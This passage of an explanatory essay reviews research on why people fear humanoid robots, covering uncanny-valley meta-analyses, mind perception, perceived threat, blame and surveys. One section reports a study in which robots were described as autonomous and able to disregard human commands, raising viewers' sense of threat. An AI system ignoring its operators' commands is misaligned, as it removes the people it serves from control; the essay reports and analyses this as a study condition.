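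After a small correction for sample size, the average effect size was 1.01, which psychologists consider large. If the answers follow a bell curve, this means the typical reaction to a figure in the uncanny valley is worse than about 84% of reactions to the figure it is compared with. Small studies reported suspiciously large effects, probably because journals rarely publish small studies that find nothing. When Diel and colleagues left out the 66 least precise results, the average fell to 0.68, which lowers the 84% to about 75%.

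Figures in the uncanny valley did worse than real people or their nearest equivalent by 1.34, but worse than less human-like figures by only 0.64. A robot maker can't build a real person, so the second comparison is the relevant one for deciding whether to give a machine a lifelike face.

Many of these studies also did not show people a robot. Some stretched the features of a photographed face, which produced the largest effect of any method (1.46), and others blended two pictures in steps. Pictures of existing robots and characters may differ in lighting, pose and expression as well as in human likeness. Only three studies using such pictures had standardised them, and their average effect of 0.82 was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

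*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* covered only real robots, seen in person, on video or in photographs. It combined 49 studies, in which 3,556 people had rated robots on the same questionnaire for human likeness and likeability. Liking rose with human likeness and levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the scale, with no drop. But almost no robots were rated as human-like enough to show the drop Mori predicted, since the median score for human likeness was 2.61 out of 5 and the highest was 4.14. A third of the ratings were of a single model, NAO, a small plastic humanoid. The analysis therefore neither confirms nor refutes Mori's valley. It counts against his idea about movement, since moving robots seemed more human than still ones but no less likeable, although only 19 of the 131 ratings were of still robots.

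Human likeness explained only about 5% of the differences in liking between samples. The studies were also weak, with a median of 21 participants, mostly students or university staff.

The humanoids in the recorded incidents, such as Unitree's H1 and G1, have a human outline but no skin or facial features. They probably belong with NAO on the rising part of the curve, before the valley, so any fear of them is unlikely to come from a nearly human face.

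### Unease and the expectation of danger

Feeling uneasy about a human-like figure is different from believing it will do harm, and a questionnaire can measure one without the other. Someone who shudders at a wax figure, for example, doesn't usually expect it to attack. The two do overlap. In one analysis that Diel and colleagues describe, the words "uncanny" and "eerie" grouped with words about threat, and in another, fear and disgust predicted eeriness better than general anxiety did. The largest effects in their review came from an index called "threatening", which averaged answers about how threatening, eerie, uncanny, dominant and harmless a figure seemed. A high score might therefore come from people who thought the figure would hurt them or from people who merely found it creepy.

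Liking is also a poor measure of unease. Diel and colleagues give the example of the train conductor in the animated film *The Polar Express*, a warm character whose computer-generated face many viewers find unsettling. Robots that don't unsettle people can still be dangerous. Hardly anyone would call a non-humanoid factory arm uncanny, but one pinned the engineer at Tesla's plant in Texas.

Neither measurement provides evidence about what a robot will do, since people can trust a robot with a badly designed reward or dread a safe one. Fitting a G1 with a silicone face might double its eeriness scores. But its walking policy takes in joint angles and tilt, not people's reactions, so the robot would kick as often as before unless the extra weight upset its balance.

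A robot's appearance can change how people behave near it, and this affects the risk of injury, because a spinning leg can only hit a child who is within reach. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work showing that a robot's looks influence how far away people stand, and that people vandalise human-like robots less than machine-like ones. A friendly face could therefore protect the robot from damage while drawing people close enough to be hurt.

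### Machines that seem to feel

Human-like robots might disturb people because they appear to have minds. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, distinguished two abilities people associate with a mind: experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear, and agency, the capacity to plan and exercise self-control. In each of three experiments, they asked people how uneasy, unnerved and "creeped out" they felt, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

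The first experiment used a single robot, Kaspar, which looks like a child from the front. In subway stations and dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 120 people watched 12 seconds of video showing either its face or the wiring at its back, chosen at random. The second experiment asked 45 people to read about a supercomputer, and the third asked 44 people to read about a man. The last column of the table shows the result of the formula above.

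| Subject | Compared versions | Average unease | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspar | Face visible; only wiring visible | 1.77; 1.32 | 0.7 |
| Supercomputer | Able to feel hunger and fear; ordinary | 3.27; 1.22 | 4.8 |
| Man | Unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear; normal | 2.88; 1.88 | 1.2 |

Changing agency made little difference. People rated a supercomputer that could plan and act independently at 1.36, close to the ordinary one, and a man who couldn't plan at 1.98, close to the normal one. People rated Kaspar higher for experience when they saw its face (1.71 against 1.30), but not for agency, and those who credited the robot with more feeling were more uneasy. On this account, people expect only living things to feel, and are unsettled by a machine that seems to have feelings or a person who seems to lack them.

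The figure of 4.8 is so high in large part because it was calculated by dividing by the spread of the ratings, which was very small for the ordinary computer because its ratings clustered near the bottom of the scale. Only about 15 people read each version, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected, since one text stated outright that a computer could feel hunger. The Kaspar result is smaller and more believable, though the average was well below the middle of the scale even when the robot's face was visible. The experimenters also knew which video each participant was watching, which can influence answers.

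Later results conflict over whether agency makes robots eerier. In four online experiments, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) described a new generation of robots to participants. Participants again found robots that could feel the eeriest, but they also found robots that could plan and control themselves eerier than robots that were merely tools. The results may differ because a robot that can plan can also walk up to someone, which a computer cannot do.

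Perceiving a mind in a robot can't be the whole explanation either. Gray and Wegner mention a study in which monkeys showed the uncanny valley, and they list facial features, threat avoidance and difficulty categorising the figure as other possible causes. In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten showed people pictures of mechanical robots, two-legged humanoids and androids. Androids raised the most concern about damage to humans, followed by humanoids and then mechanical robots. People's sense that androids blurred the line between humans and machines accounted for the difference, while the feelings or mental abilities they attributed to the robots did not.

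This is some of the most direct evidence that a human shape increases the harm people expect from robots. But "damage to humans" here includes harm to people as a group and to their identity, so someone who worries that androids will make people feel less special can give the same answer as someone who worries about physical injury.

### Robots that outperform people or ignore them

Yogeeswaran and colleagues partly separated these worries. They showed 311 people in the United States a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with a robot. The robot was either Geminoid HI-2, an android copy of the engineer who designed it, or NAO, filmed to look about as large. The voice and words were the same for both robots. In half the videos, the robot and the narrator claimed that such robots could outperform people at tasks such as tennis, weight-lifting and chess. In the other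 half, they said only that the robots could do these things.

Participants then rated how much robots in general threatened human jobs, resources and safety, and how much they threatened human identity, both on a scale of 1 to 7. They rated their support for robotics research from 1 to 10.

| Claim in the video | Robot | Threat to jobs, resources and safety | Threat to identity | Support for research |
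|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people | Geminoid | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Outperforms people | NAO | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Can do the tasks | Geminoid | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Can do the tasks | NAO | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

The android seemed more threatening than NAO only when the video included a claim that the robot could outperform people. The standardised difference was then about 0.5 for threat to jobs, resources and safety, and 0.6 for threat to identity. Without the claim, the two robots seemed about equally threatening on both measures, and support for research was slightly higher for the android. The claim did not make NAO seem more threatening.

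In this experiment, human likeness therefore produced the fear only in combination with superior ability, which makes sense if people see such a robot as a rival. But the two robots also differ in other ways. NAO looks rather like a toy, so its friendliness may have cancelled out its boasting, and the researchers did not test a plainly mechanical robot. The scale that includes safety also covers job losses, which robots could cause without misbehaving. One of its statements, "In the long run, robots pose a direct threat to human safety and wellbeing", comes closer to the fear that robots will turn on people, but the published averages combine it with the others.

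In *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), American participants watched a video of robots performing various tasks. Some saw the robots presented as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, while others saw them presented as only able to follow commands. Those who saw the autonomous robots rated robots in general as more threatening to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. The sense of threat statistically accounted for at least part of these differences.

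The title suggests that autonomy frightens people, but the video varied both the robots' autonomy and their ability to disregard commands. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is autonomous, yet nobody expects it to ignore the off switch. Being told that a machine can disregard commands is a good reason to think it more dangerous, so the participants may have drawn a sensible conclusion from what they heard. Showing a third group robots that act alone but always obey would separate the two effects. The ratings depended on what viewers believed about the robots, whether or not the robots could really refuse an order.

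### Whether a human shape raises expectations

Evidence is mixed on whether a human shape leads people to overestimate a robot's ability. Before their main experiment, Yogeeswaran and colleagues asked 85 people to judge the same two robots. Participants rated Geminoid as clearly more human-looking (5.10 against 4.05 out of 7), but rated both robots as about equally capable of physical tasks (5.66 and 5.71) and mental tasks (6.04 and 5.81). Each robot had just listed its talents, so participants had little need to guess from its appearance. The result might have been different with silent robots.

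People's expectations of a robot's manners seem to depend more on its shape. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite work by Syrdal and others in which a human-like appearance led people to expect a robot to follow social norms, and add that people are less satisfied when it doesn't. They also cite studies in which people felt more embarrassed by a human-like robot during a medical check-up, and calmer when a machine-like robot rescued them.

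This could contribute to accidents. People expect a dancer to stop when a child wanders too close, and they may unthinkingly expect the same of a robot with a human body, though they wouldn't expect it of a washing machine. A robot performing a learned routine that takes in no information about bystanders can't stop for the child.

### Blame for the same act

Testing whether a human shape attracts blame requires showing people the same act by two robots that differ only in appearance. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016) came close in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*. They described a dilemma in which four people will die unless one person is sacrificed to save them. People blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. When the researchers added pictures, this reversal appeared for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a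 humanoid one.

So a human shape changed moral judgement by making people hold the robot to something closer to a human standard. This doesn't always mean more blame, since people might blame a humanoid less than a mechanical robot for failing to act.

The dilemma also involved a deliberate choice, unlike most of the recorded incidents. To study reactions to a kick, researchers could film the same leg making the same swing on a G1 and on a bare test rig, then ask viewers what caused it, whether it was deliberate and who should pay. Such comparisons between a humanoid and a plain machine are much rarer than comparisons between a robot and a person.

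People also blame machines that don't look human. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, including AI systems, animals and objects. Among the AI systems, they held a self-driving Tesla most responsible for harm, and as responsible as a chimpanzee. Yet they thought AI systems had very little capacity to feel, and rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. The Tesla's rating suggests that a machine's potential to cause serious harm may affect blame more than a human-like appearance does.

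*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault, summarises mixed earlier findings. In one experiment, people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot to a similar degree. In another, when a human driver and an automated one both made a mistake, people blamed the automated one less. In a third, people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. People hold both developers and users financially responsible for harm that a machine causes, but expect developers to pay more.

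The same study refers to the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for the tendency to put too much responsibility on the nearest human operator. An engineer holding a robot's remote control could easily be blamed this way. People who talk of a robot "attacking" someone may overlook the person who started the routine, but blaming only the operator is also a mistake, because the policy then goes unexamined.

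A single incident may also affect how people see other machines. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) tested this with chatbots and human assistants that behaved immorally. In the first experiment, with 720 people, one offender's behaviour lowered opinions of its whole group, whether chatbots or humans. In the second, with 684 people, the offender had a name and the text described it simply as an AI or a human. This time, opinions of the group fell for AIs but not for humans. A viral video of one G1 could plausibly lower opinions of humanoids as a whole, including those of makers with better safety records. However, the experiments tested reactions to immoral behaviour rather than to a physical act such as a kick, and no participant saw a robot.

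### What surveys ask

Experiments compare reactions under different conditions, usually in small or unrepresentative groups. Large surveys give a better idea of what a population thinks, if the question is clear.

In the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys, the share of respondents across the European Union with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014 and 61% in 2017. The earlier surveys asked about robots, but the 2017 survey asked about "robots and artificial intelligence", so some of the drop after 2014 may reflect opinions of software. In a Eurobarometer published in February 2025, more than 60% took a positive view of robots and AI at work, but that question is narrower, so the result doesn't establish that the decline has stopped.

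People can view robots favourably in general and still firmly object to particular uses. In the 2012 survey that found 70% in favour, 60% thought that robots should be banned from caring for children, elderly people and disabled people. In these jobs, a humanoid would have to touch someone who may be unable to move away. The objection might come from fear of injury or equally from a belief that care should be human, and there is no way to tell which from the survey question.

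*"Scary Robots"* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about four hopes and four fears for AI that Cave and Dihal had drawn from fiction and other writing. Only two of the eight, the hopes for an easier life and a longer one, produced more excitement than concern, so people were worried about some of the hopes too. The survey was about AI rather than humanoids, but about a quarter of the respondents took AI to mean robots.

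Research on actual social robots gives a milder picture. *A Systematic Review of Attitudes, Anxiety, Acceptance, and Trust Towards Social Robots* (Naneva et al., 2020) combined 97 studies with more than 13,000 participants and converted the results to a scale from −1 to 1. Attitudes were generally positive, and people were willing to interact with the robots. Differences in method may help explain the contrast with the British survey, which asked people to imagine AI taking over work, relationships or power. The review mostly covered small or slow machines in studies that people had agreed to join, and someone terrified of robots is unlikely to volunteer.

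None of these figures applies directly to a 30-kilogram humanoid in the kitchen. A fair survey about such a robot would describe its size and strength, say whether a person can operate it remotely, and ask separately about falls, privacy, lost jobs and deliberate attack. A general question such as "Are you afraid of robots?" does not separate these concerns, so a newspaper can report the answers as fear of an uprising.

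### Are Japanese people fonder of robots?

Tests have given little support to the idea that Japanese people are unusually fond of robots. In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots*, Bartneck and colleagues (2007) gave 467 people from seven countries a 14-item questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots. Participants from the United States were the most positive and those from Mexico the most negative, while the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests.

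About half of the participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and the rest came from universities, so neither group was representative of a country's population. The Aibo enthusiasts had more positive attitudes, and a difference between two countries could therefore partly reflect who answered. But if Japanese people were much fonder of robots, even these samples should have shown some sign of it.

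Yogeeswaran and colleagues list further comparisons. Japanese participants disliked androids more than Americans did in a 2008 study by Bartneck, and more than Australians did in a 2014 study. In another study, Chinese participants were more negative about robots than Americans were. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) found few differences between Japanese and American participants, in what people said or in tests designed to detect attitudes they might not admit to.

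The answer also depends on the type of robot. Someone can like Astro Boy and robot dogs but still dislike a silicone robot made to look like a real engineer.

### Whether films cause the fear

Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that films in which androids fight humans may explain why capable androids seem threatening. They did not test this, and studies of the effect of fiction give the idea little support.

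Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome*, asked 379 older adults, with an average age of 66, which robots they could recall from the media and how anxious they felt about robots. Those who recalled more robots were less anxious, the opposite of what we would expect if films spread fear. People who recalled human-like robots, or robots they felt sorry for, also had more positive attitudes towards robots.

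This is a correlation, and the cause could run either way. Films may make robots familiar and therefore less alarming, but people who already like robots may watch more films about them and remember them better. A third factor, such as an interest in technology, could produce both. For the same reasons, a survey showing that anxious people had seen more films about killer robots would not show that the films caused their anxiety.

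In *Optimus Primed*, Banks (2020) looked for links between the fictional robots people recalled, their ideas of what a robot is and their judgement of a real one. The characters people recalled had little connection with their ideas of how robots work, but sympathy for fictional robots seemed to be linked to how they judged the real robot socially. Again, the study did not experimentally test the effect of watching fiction.

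*Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015) reports an experiment in which 75 participants met Telenoid, a pale robot with a human face and stumps in place of limbs. Beforehand, some read a science-fiction short story about the robot, some read a factual leaflet, and the rest read nothing. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie than the other two groups did. Because the researchers assigned the reading, a prior fondness for robots probably doesn't explain the difference. The story apparently helped readers make sense of an odd-looking object in a way the leaflet did not.

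However, reading one short story is very different from watching decades of films like *The Terminator*, and finding a robot eerie on the day doesn't show what someone believes robots will do in future. A better test of whether films make people fear robots would randomly assign people to watch *M3GAN* or a thriller with a human killer, then ask them a few weeks later how likely they think a household robot is to hurt someone, and why.
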